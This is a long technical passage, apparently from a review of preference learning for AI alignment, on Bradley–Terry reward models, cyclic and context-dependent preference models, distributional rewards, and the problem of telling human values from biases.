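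The reward models trained on these datasets reproduced the annotators' overall priorities fairly well. A single score can therefore preserve how a group usually resolves conflicts between principles, but it doesn't record what anyone was thinking in a particular case or whether there was a conflict at all. A response that is narrowly preferred in a difficult conflict can outscore the alternative by the same margin as one that is slightly better on a single principle.

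Llama-3 8B didn't share those priorities after RLHF, and Buyl and colleagues conclude that the method may fail to pass them on. However, its results were almost the same before RLHF. The test also asked the model to compare two responses, whereas RLHF trains a model to write them, so the reward model's priorities may have affected Llama's writing without changing its comparisons. On HH-RLHF, Llama went against the consensus more often than chance, so the question format may also have skewed its answers.

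### When one score is enough

A single score is probably adequate when one response is clearly better, most annotators recognize this, and the developer only needs to know which response to prefer. Sun and colleagues defend reward models by appealing to the last condition. A reward model that ranks responses correctly will still pick the best one, even if it predicts a 70% chance that an annotator will prefer that response to another when the real figure is 90%.

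Clear differences between scores also make the order of the options easier to learn, because a moderate error won't reverse it. Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data by spreading the true scores out more evenly without changing their order. Their reward models ranked the options more accurately, especially when trained on few comparisons.

The comparisons must also cover the kinds of response that the model will later have to score. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself was right 82% of the time, compared with 74–75% for those trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety. The test labels came from another reward model, so the experiment didn't test preferences that a single score can't represent.

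How well the Bradley–Terry formula fits also depends on how developers collect the response pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that it fits exactly if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from separate, independent sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. It may fit poorly if people create each preferred response by editing the rejected one.

Some evidence suggests that a single score loses little information to cycles in large collections of votes. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. In the 70% cycle, the loss is about 0.12 bits, or 35 times as much.

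That result supports using a single score to rank language models. It is weaker evidence about individual moral questions, because each figure averages over many people and prompts, so cycles on particular prompts could cancel out. Xing also excluded ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. When he counted them as half a win for each side, the evidence for cycles weakened (p = 0.06).

The defence based on order also doesn't fully apply to RLHF, where the size of the gap matters. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard result that the ideal trained model produces each response with probability proportional to

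original probability × e^(score ÷ β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend A or B before RLHF, and 70% of annotators prefer A. The gap in scores is 0.85. If β is 1, the trained model recommends A 70% of the time, but if β is 0.1, it recommends A almost 4,800 times as often as B. When the scores are equal, the odds stay as they were before RLHF, so the model's earlier training decides which patient it recommends.

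## Models that represent cycles, context effects and mixed attitudes

A single score per response can't represent cyclic preferences, change with the other options on offer, or show that people disagree about the response. Researchers have tried to fix these problems by replacing the score with a vector, letting the score depend on the choice set, or predicting a distribution of scores. Each kind of model can fit data that a single score can't, but that fit doesn't show that the people behind the data had inconsistent preferences or that any one of them was ambivalent.

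### Arrows instead of scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced the General Preference Model (GPM). A language model reads the prompt and one response, and outputs a vector. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the log-odds that people choose i over j are

s(i, j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

Swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the preference score, so a model that predicts a 70% chance that A is preferred to B always predicts a 30% chance that B is preferred to A.

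If the vectors have length 1, s(i, j) is the sine of the angle from i anticlockwise to j. A response is therefore more likely to beat any other that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Suppose A points to 0°, B to 120° and C to 240°. The sine of 120° is 0.87, which gives A a 70% chance of beating B. B has the same chance against C, and C against A. The Bradley–Terry model could only average out this cycle. The formula also covers ordinary rankings, because it reduces to xᵢ − xⱼ, the Bradley–Terry model, when y is 1 for every response.

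The full GPM gives each response several pairs of numbers and adds up their contributions, with weights that depend on the prompt. An older method, which shows a language model two responses at once, can also represent cycles, but its result may change with the order in which they are shown. Comparing every pair among 100 responses with the older method takes 4,950 runs of the model, while the GPM needs 100, one for each response.

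The GPM can also distinguish two kinds of tie. When two responses have equal Bradley–Terry scores, the Bradley–Terry model makes the same predictions for both against every rival. In the GPM, two responses whose arrows point in opposite directions also tie at 50%, but each beats the rivals that the other loses to. The GPM can therefore distinguish near-duplicates from responses with different strengths, but only by how they do against other responses.

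Zhang and colleagues tested the GPM on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately on several criteria. In one dataset, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness and helpfulness beat honesty. The GPM predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model got 50–63% right. The Bradley–Terry model produces a fixed ranking, which can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the best it could do. The test shows that the GPM can learn cycles, but researchers built these cycles into the data and did not observe them in people's choices.

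### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The GPM can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. With two numbers per response it never can, because the arrows for the responses in a cycle go all the way round the circle, and a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. More numbers help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that however many numbers a GPM uses per response, there is some cycle for which it can't represent a response that beats every member.

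Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score to the GPM:

s(i, j) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic part.

If the cyclic part is always between −1 and 1, a response whose score is 2 points higher than that of every response in the cycle beats each of them at least 73% of the time.

Any table of log-odds splits into a ranking part and a cyclic part in exactly one way. In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The ranking part gives A a score of 0.27, B 0.53 and C −0.80. The cyclic part adds 0.66 to the log-odds of A against B, B against C and C against A. For A against B, the total is 0.27 − 0.53 + 0.66 = 0.40, which matches the observed 60%. The ranking part alone puts B first, even though A beats both B and C, so treating the ranking part as what people really prefer and the cyclic part as noise would be a mistake.

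A trained HRC doesn't completely separate the ranking from the cyclic part either. The split is exact only if the vectors average to zero, and Huang and colleagues report an average of (0.13, −0.51) for one of their models. They acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ranking.

### Choosing when nothing comes first

When preferences form a cycle, there is no best response to train toward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead treats training as a game between two policies, which are rules that assign a probability to each possible response. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the first policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

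In the 70% cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time ties with every opponent, so it is the equilibrium. If one response beats every rival more than half the time, the equilibrium is to always give it. In the 60–60–88 example, Nash learning would therefore choose A, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit ranked B first.

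The equilibrium mix doesn't measure how much people like each response. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium mix is then 57% C, 29% A and 14% B. C gets the largest share because it beats A, even though C wins only 45% of its comparisons on average and A wins 65%.

Like RLHF, Nash learning penalises a policy for moving away from the original language model. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), this penalty guarantees a unique equilibrium. If everyone is as torn as Ines and every pair splits evenly, all policies tie. Nash learning then has no advantage over a single score, and the model keeps answering as it did before training.

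### Do the gains come from cycles?

Both papers report that their models do better than Bradley–Terry on standard benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of items each model got right, using the best result for each method.

| Benchmark | Base model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
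| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

These gains are poor evidence that the models learned cycles in human preferences. Each RewardBench item has one better and one worse response, and most RewardBench 2 items involve picking the best of four. A model that gives each response a single score could get all of these items right, so the improvement must come from something else, such as the extra flexibility of a larger output.

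RewardBench 2 also has a section on ties, where several answers are equally correct. With Llama, HRC scored 74.51% there and the other two methods scored 73.53%, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that HRC handles non-strict preferences well. But the scores are all multiples of 1/102, so the lead seems to be a single item. The highest average with Llama, 71.25%, came from a variant of HRC without the unit-length constraint, which the paper uses to justify the split into two parts.

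Training language models with these reward models gave mixed results. In 12 matched comparisons, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with either GPM or Bradley–Terry rewards, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. The GPM-trained model won more often in all 12, but its answers were longer, in one case by 65%. After a correction for length, it was ahead in only two.

Huang and colleagues got their best result with Gemma rewards when they used a schedule that starts with the ranking part alone and gradually adds the cyclic part. The schedule raised the length-corrected win rate by 1.75 points over HRC without it. But even in the third and last round, the ranking part counted almost four times as much as the cyclic part, so the improvement may come more from giving cycles less weight than from representing them.

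Because these models pool answers from many people, they can show a cycle that no individual holds. Nash learning defines a preference as the choice of a randomly chosen annotator, and the GPM and HRC don't take the annotator's identity as an input. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) also separates a ranking from a cycle, but its model shrinks the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it, and estimates the probability that some consistent ranking fits. This would suit one person's repeated choices well, but so far the model has been applied only to simulations and to dominance contests between animals.

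### Utilities that depend on the other options

The GPM compares two responses at a time, so it can't show how a third option affects a choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, predict choices from larger sets. Their model takes in all the options on offer, with or without a description of each, and outputs the probability that people will choose each one. The utility of option j is

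u(j) = base utility + a term for each other option present + a term for each pair of other options + …

and the probability of choosing j is e^u(j) divided by the sum of e^u over the whole set.

Recall the two flats, A (cheap but far from work) and B (expensive but close). Suppose each has a base utility of 0, so people choose each half the time. The decoy, which is worse than A on both counts, has a base utility of −2, and its presence adds 0.5 to A. The middle flat has a base utility of 0 and gains 0.5 only when both A and B are present. These invented numbers reproduce both context effects:

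| Flats on offer | Utilities | Predicted shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 0, 0 | 50%, 50% |
| A, B, decoy | 0.5, 0, −2 | 59%, 36%, 5% |
| A, B, middle | 0, 0, 0.5 | 27%, 27%, 45% |

In the second row, A's share rises when the decoy appears, which is the attraction effect. The third row shows the compromise effect. People choose the middle flat 1.6 times as often as either extreme, although they would choose the two equally often if offered only the middle flat and one extreme. We can't tell from the choices whether the decoy makes A more attractive or B less attractive, because the formula depends only on differences between utilities.

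With 11 options, each option would need 1,024 separate terms, so DeepHalo uses a neural network to calculate them. Each layer summarises the whole set and uses the summary to adjust every option. In the basic design, one layer captures the effects of single options, two layers add the effects of pairs, and so on. Researchers can therefore limit how complex the context effects are by limiting the number of layers.

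Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with invented sales figures for soft drinks. When only Coke and 7-Up are available, each gets half the sales. When Pepsi is added, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up keeps its half. DeepHalo correctly finds that Pepsi lowers Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's. But context need not affect any individual consumer here. Fixed individual rankings produce the same figures if half of consumers rank the colas first, half rank the other drinks first, and nearly all prefer Pepsi to Coke.

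A mixture of fixed rankings can't produce the attraction effect in the flats example. If everyone has a fixed ranking, a new option can only take choices away from the others, so A's share couldn't rise from 50% to 59%. The compromise figures could come from such a mixture, although some people would have to rank both extremes above the middle flat.

DeepHalo predicted choices in real data better than the models it was compared with. The table shows the typical probability each model assigned to the option people chose, converted from the paper's log-likelihoods on test data.

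| Choices | Fixed utilities | Best rival | DeepHalo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | 47.1% | 47.3% |
| Shopping trips, San Francisco area | 17.8% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| Trips to work, San Francisco area | 38.7% | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| Trips in London | 42.1% | 52.3% | 52.6% |
| Hotel searches on Expedia | 7.2% | 7.9% | 8.0% |

Context may explain little of the improvement over fixed utilities. On the London trips, a neural model that ignores the other options reached 50.5%, so context effects account for at most about two of DeepHalo's ten extra points. None of these datasets comes from an experiment that added a decoy or a middle option, so the results don't show that DeepHalo learned either effect from people. On the shopping trips, a version limited to the effects of single options and pairs fitted almost as well as the full model, with a loss of 1.5339 against 1.5331. Zhang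 and colleagues conclude that simple context effects are enough to describe real choices, but this result comes from one dataset of about 3,000 trips.

A model couldn't learn context effects from standard RLHF data, because annotators see only two responses at a time. Developers would have to show people the same two responses both as a pair and alongside a third.

### Distributions of scores

Mixed attitudes need another kind of model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) starts from "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. In its example, students compare answers from a chatbot, and a minority with low incomes care a lot about information on Pell Grants, a form of financial aid in the US. Suppose that 80% of students prefer an answer without this information by 1 point and 20% prefer one with it by 10 points.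 The answer with the information is better by 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of its comparisons.

When annotators differ like this, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by how often they win, not by their average value. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) calls this a Borda-rule aggregate, after a voting method that rewards candidates for each rival they beat. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single one. Developers can then treat a wide distribution as a sign that something hidden may be affecting the answers.

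*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this with ratings from 1 to 9. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 become the distribution. The predicted probability that A beats B is

P(A over B) = sum over ratings s of P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s).

Suppose a model gives response A a score of 2 or 8 with equal probability and always gives response B a 5. Each response then wins half the time, which fits the data perfectly if annotators are evenly split between them. The fit is just as good if the scores are swapped, so we can't tell from this comparison which response people disagree about. Comparisons with other responses may help.

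The formula also treats the two ratings as independent. Suppose half of the annotators rate A at 9 and B at 8, while the other half rate A at 3 and B at 2. Every annotator prefers A, but the formula predicts that A will win only 75% of the time, because it doesn't account for the fact that annotators who rate A low also rate B low.

To score a response with the model, the paper averages the distribution. A response that half of people rate 2 and half rate 8 then gets the same reward as one that everybody rates 5, so a language model trained on that reward gets no information about the disagreement.

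The method seems to improve accuracy. When the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss instead, it did 1.1–2.1% worse across the benchmarks. They also argue that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement between annotators, but their main experiments measure how well the model picks better responses and judges their quality, not whether its wide distributions match real disagreement.

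One of their improvements may make the model worse at representing divided opinion. They label some responses as good, normal or bad and train the model to concentrate its ratings in the matching third of the scale. This made its confidence more accurate, cutting the average calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%. But if half of the annotators love a response and half hate it, a "normal" label pushes the predicted ratings towards the middle.

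The width of a distribution doesn't measure ambivalence either. Ines might see strong reasons for and against giving the kidney to A and still rate that choice at 5 every time. The model would represent her ratings as a single narrow peak, just as it would for someone who found the choice mediocre.

### Hidden types of annotator

Some developers prefer to divide annotators into types and learn separate preferences for each type. They can't do this with only one comparison from each anonymous annotator. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The splits would be the same if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Yet nobody ranks B last in the first population, and nobody ranks A last in the second. However many of these comparisons the developers collect, they can't tell whether A or B is the safer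 compromise.

Raheja and Pochhi credit Qin and colleagues with showing that developers need rankings of three or more responses to identify the types. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues. In the example, one ranking from each person would be enough to tell the two populations apart.

Developers could also link answers from the same person. Without those links, two populations can look the same even if everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in one population but prefers C to B in the other. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of learning methods can't reliably use anonymous data to estimate how much people differ, but that two answers from each person make this possible.

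Even rankings or linked answers don't always show whether judgments vary between people or within one person. If Ines's weights shift from day to day, her answers over a month can match those that a group of people with different fixed weights would give in a day. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same person the same question more than once.

Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the system or ask people for more information. With 512 anonymous answers per question and nothing else, the developer did little better than chance. Adding repeated questions and an option to decline made the decision reliable. However, few preference datasets have hundreds of answers to the same comparison.

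## Telling a value from a mistake

A model can reproduce every cycle and context effect in someone's choices without showing which choices the person would stand by. To help a smoker who regrets each cigarette, a system has to decide whether the smoking reflects a preference or is a mistake. Evans and colleagues model how people with different goals and weaknesses would behave, then infer a person's goals and weaknesses from their actual behaviour.

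### One lunch, two sets of preferences

The main human weakness in their model is a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. A reward d steps away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. This can make people abandon their plans. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes.

In the paper's main example, Alice is looking for lunch. The neighbourhood has a vegetarian cafe and two identical branches of a donut store. She sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, which passes the farther donut branch, and eats at that branch instead.

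To see what this reveals about her preferences, suppose that a donut is worth 5 to her and k is 1. The nearer branch is 3 steps from where she starts, the farther one is 4 steps away and the cafe is 6. (These numbers are invented.) What the cafe is worth to her depends on how she plans:

- If Alice plans consistently and doesn't discount, she ate a donut because she likes donuts more. The cafe is worth less than 5.
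- If she gives in to temptation, the cafe is worth between 8.75 and 15. At the start, it must have seemed better than the nearer donut branch, so a seventh of its value must be more than 5 ÷ 4. At the door of the farther branch, a donut counts in full and the cafe for only a third of its value, so she gives in only if the cafe is worth less than 15.

Her route fits the second explanation better, because a consistent donut lover would have gone to the nearer branch. But she may not have known that the nearer branch was open, or she may have wandered at random. The model assigns a probability to each of these explanations.

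Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation. Beth has the same tastes but foresees this, so she avoids the donuts by taking a longer route to the cafe. An observer who didn't account for temptation would have to treat her detour as a random error.

The researchers then showed 50 people three lunch choices by the same fictional person, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the human judges agreed. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. The human result only weakly supports the model with temptation, because an even split is within its 7-point margin of error. In another experiment, which gave no background on the person's tastes or knowledge, temptation ranked below false beliefs and plain preference as an explanation. The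 model ranked temptation lower because it explains the choice only for a narrow range of values, like the range from 8.75 to 15 above.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Evans and colleagues start from a short list of possible errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without such a list. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skills and biases.

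Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner simply ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Further observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose a surgeon has to choose between P, who has waited longer, and Q, who has more dependants. She picks P when the form lists waiting time first and Q when it lists dependants first. Most people would say that she cares about both and that the order sways her. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supplies three other explanations that fit her record just as well:

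| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | What would serve her goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She is indifferent | Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything |
| She is perfectly rational | P when waiting time comes first, Q when dependants come first | She always picks the best option | Copying her choices, including the effect of the order |
| She is perfectly irrational | Q when waiting time comes first, P when dependants come first | She always picks the worst option | Doing the opposite of what she does |

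These explanations make the same predictions about every form she might see, but a system designed to help the surgeon would give the kidney to different patients depending on which explanation it accepted. This differs from physics, where, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, we can use either of two theories if their predictions are always identical.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't separate values from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to generate the surgeon's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The three explanations in the table consist of that program plus a few instructions, such as "pick the option with the highest reward", so they are close to the minimum length. Any explanation can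 also be reversed by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner. This adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't even determine whether someone is pursuing a goal competently or its opposite incompetently.

The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly the order sways her and which of her habits are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include many details like this. They also cite evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds about it. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could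 design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

The observer needs what they call *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share many of these, because they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. The list of weaknesses that Evans and colleagues use is one such assumption. The proof doesn't rule out good inferences from modest assumptions, but it means that a system won't discover which of the surgeon's habits are mistakes just by predicting her better.

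### Reward, attention and default habits

Preference datasets have a similar problem even when the list of possible distortions is short. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal a default tendency plus attention times the true difference. If 73% of annotators choose A, the log-odds are 1, and all three rows of this table fit:

| Default towards A | Attention | True difference (A minus B) | Interpretation |
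| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | A is somewhat better |
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | A is much better, but the difference is hard to notice |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | A is worse, but people pick it out of habit, perhaps because it is more fluent |

Xing proves that for any true scores and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choices exactly. More annotators would only measure the total of 1 more precisely. If we assume there are no defaults, the true scores have to agree with the majority on every pair, but the size of the differences between scores is still unknown.

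Experiments can separate some of these possibilities. Swapping the order of the two responses would reveal a habit of picking whichever comes first, but not a habit of picking the more fluent one. Researchers can also measure the combined effect of attention, effort and eyesight if they know the true difference between the options. In the task with tilted bars, the experimenters set that difference, and it affected the most sensitive participant's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive participant's. Experimenters can't set the true difference between two kidney patients in this way.

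### The case for keeping quirks

A system that models someone's preferences will often be unsure whether a quirk is a value or a bias. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, Armstrong argues that it should usually keep the quirk, because he thinks value is fragile and worries more about losing a valid preference than about treating a bias as a preference. For example, if losing a real value is nine times as bad as keeping a bias, the system should keep any quirk that has more than a 10% chance of being a value.

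Armstrong also expects satisfying quirks to cause little loss, and compares them to a one-off price control on bread. Bakers respond with smaller loaves and more cake, so the rule does little harm. The loss would be much larger if the government kept adding rules to block each new response. He thinks quirks resemble the one-off rule because they compete with a person's other preferences and aren't consistent enough to block every workaround. For example, an AI system could respect people's fear of terrorism by providing visible security measures, while diverting as little effort as possible from preventing other deaths.

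Armstrong calls this reasoning by weak analogy. A reader objected that a system able to work around biases could also work around real preferences. The objection seems strong because Armstrong's two reasons for keeping quirks conflict. If a quirk might be a real value, satisfying it with as little effort as possible could lose most of what made it worth keeping.

### The money pump

The traditional argument against inconsistent preferences is that they can cost a person money without limit. The earlier rule about waiting times and dependants produced a cycle among three kidney patients, in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P.

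Suppose a hospital follows this rule and has promised the kidney to R. Changing the recipient costs 100 in paperwork, which the hospital thinks is worth paying for a better choice. It pays 100 to switch from R to Q, 100 to switch from Q to P, and 100 to switch from P back to R. It has now spent 300, and the kidney is promised to R again. This is called a money pump, and Lichtenstein's student lost 149 points to a two-step version.

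The hospital loses money only if someone offers it the three changes in turn and it considers each one separately. It could avoid this by remembering the earlier changes and stopping. This supports Armstrong's view that isolated inconsistencies cost little, but a system that makes thousands of trades on someone's behalf would be more exposed, especially if other traders looked for cycles in its preferences.

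The argument also doesn't show which comparison is the mistake. The hospital could break the cycle by dropping any one of the three. Dropping "R beats P" puts P first, dropping "P beats Q" puts Q first, and dropping "Q beats R" puts R first. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine which patient should get the kidney.

### Biases labelled as biases

Armstrong's later work with Rebecca Gorman suggests that serving biases can be expensive. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to what the user values, such as its genre, and five exploit weaknesses, such as its use of cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes a video is

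e^(−(preference mismatch + weakness mismatch)),

where each mismatch is the squared distance between the video's features and the user's. The value of the video to the user is 10 − 100 × preference mismatch, with 0 standing for whatever they would have done instead. If both mismatches are 0.13, the user finishes the video 77% of the time but would have been better off doing something else, because its value is −3. A video with mismatches of 0.05 and 0.70 has a value of +5, but the user finishes it only 47% of the time.

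A recommender that had full information about the user got about 77% of its videos watched, with an average user reward of −2.4. Another, which always recommended the video the user would like best, got 46% watched, with an average reward of about +3. Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that started with information about only the user's preferences or only the user's weaknesses. The two were equally successful at getting videos watched, but the one that started with the preferences did less harm at first.

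Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, reports the conclusion that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only what people want has to offer them some of it to get its way, whereas one that knows only their weaknesses can only exploit them. The advice is therefore that systems should learn preferences labelled as preferences, rather than biases labelled as biases, however powerful or aligned they are.

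The simulation is weak evidence for this conclusion, because by design only the preference features can benefit the user. The recommender's goal also mattered more than what it knew at the start. The recommender that started out knowing only the user's preferences also moved towards −2.4 in its results as it learned the user's weaknesses.

This advice is partly compatible with keeping quirks, because in both cases the system avoids labelling things as biases. But the same simulation shows how much harm a quirk can do if the system treats it as a value. If a recommender designed to benefit the user counted all ten features as equally important preferences, it would choose the video with the smallest total mismatch, as the recommender designed only to keep people watching does. The user would get −2.4 a day instead of +3. Armstrong would expect a person's other preferences to outweigh a taste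 for cliffhangers, so equal weights are an extreme case. However, the taste for cliffhangers affects every recommendation, which makes it quite different from a one-off rule about bread.

Evans and colleagues first learn biases and then deduce values from behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong would prefer systems to learn values directly. Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify values, so a direct method needs other evidence.

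### Asking people about their own choices

One source of evidence is what people think of their own preferences. *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that a system should start from the preferences a person's choices imply and subtract a bias only if the person regards it as one. For instance, someone might disown a prejudice or wish they didn't procrastinate. The smoker's regret would also count as evidence. If the surgeon said the order of the form shouldn't matter, the system could treat the order effect as a mistake and ask her to judge the case again with the order changed.

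General principles aren't enough to tell a value from a mistake, because people also endorse exceptions to them. In one story, a diner chooses apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Many people would want to avoid choosing like that. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy also lets the other options affect the choice, and that seems reasonable. A system that removed every context effect would wrongly correct the cake choice too.

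People's views about their preferences can be as unstable as the preferences themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. A system that chooses the questions could therefore steer the answers. *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests estimating what the person wanted over the past year, since the system can't influence past behaviour, but the system could still influence what the person now says about that year. Some people would also confirm the inconsistency, like the student who stood by both his choice and his price.

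Stated reasons can help when one action fits opposite goals. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. If she said she had worked out the odds, that would support the first explanation, provided she was honest and knew why she had called.

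Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at the process that produced the decision. This would be easy if Alice were a computer program with clearly named variables, but nobody can read a human brain that way. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help in practice, but interpreting her choices would again require assumptions about what people want.

### Why difficult decisions can reveal more

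Some choices also reveal more than others. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one carries a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is carries a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating. Treating is better when q is greater than c, so the probability at which the doctor starts treating patients reveals how she weighs the two mistakes.

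We can't learn anything about c from obvious cases, because every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and none treats a patient who certainly isn't. A patient with a 25% chance of a heart attack is more informative, because a doctor whose c is 0.1 will treat this patient and one whose c is 0.4 won't.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate c to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, from

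log(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how many cases fall near the doctor's threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With a tenth as many cases near the threshold, it takes 738. If every case is obvious, no number of decisions is enough.

The method can even work for a doctor who makes systematic mistakes. Suppose she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible. If the observer knows this, the formula for the number of decisions needed stays the same. If the observer has to work out which information she ignores, the method needs more decisions and a further technical condition. The assumption that she makes the best use of limited information is the kind of extra assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, so this result doesn't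 contradict theirs.

The proof also relies on several assumptions about the decision:

- There are two options, and one of them is correct.
- The observer knows how likely each option is to be correct, given what the doctor could see.
- The doctor minimises expected cost and always applies the same threshold.
- The cost of a mistake depends only on which mistake it is, although an extension lets it vary between groups of patients.

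"Difficult" here means the facts are uncertain. The method would suit Tom, who wants to know how likely each patient is to survive the operation. His choices at different odds of survival could show how much risk he would accept to help the patient with dependants. The method is much less suitable for Ines, who has all the facts, because there may be no correct choice of patient for an observer to assign a probability to.

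The assumption of a fixed threshold is also doubtful for hard moral cases. Participants in the kidney surveys changed their answers most often when the features conflicted, so a single threshold may not fit all of a person's decisions. Cases near the threshold would still be informative, but an observer would need to repeat them and allow for errors.

Even if we know a person's threshold precisely, we can't tell from it alone whether it reflects a value or a mistake. Laidlaw and Russell suggest comparing a doctor's thresholds for patients with and without insurance. If she treats insured patients at a 10% chance of a heart attack and uninsured ones only at 30%, the difference could be a deliberate policy or a prejudice she would reject, and someone would have to ask her which it is.

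## Whether language models show human context effects and cycles

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human inconsistencies as well as human opinions. If they have, researchers could test a survey on a model before giving it to people, and a hospital could find out in advance whether the layout of a form will sway its surgeons. But models can also be inconsistent in ways that people are not.

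### Treats and staples

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 everyday products. They took their predictions from an economic theory by Bordalo and colleagues, in which a shopper first categorises a purchase by recalling similar ones. For example, jam seems like a treat in an organic farm shop, so the shopper pays more attention to quality there than in a convenience store, where jam seems like a staple and price matters more.

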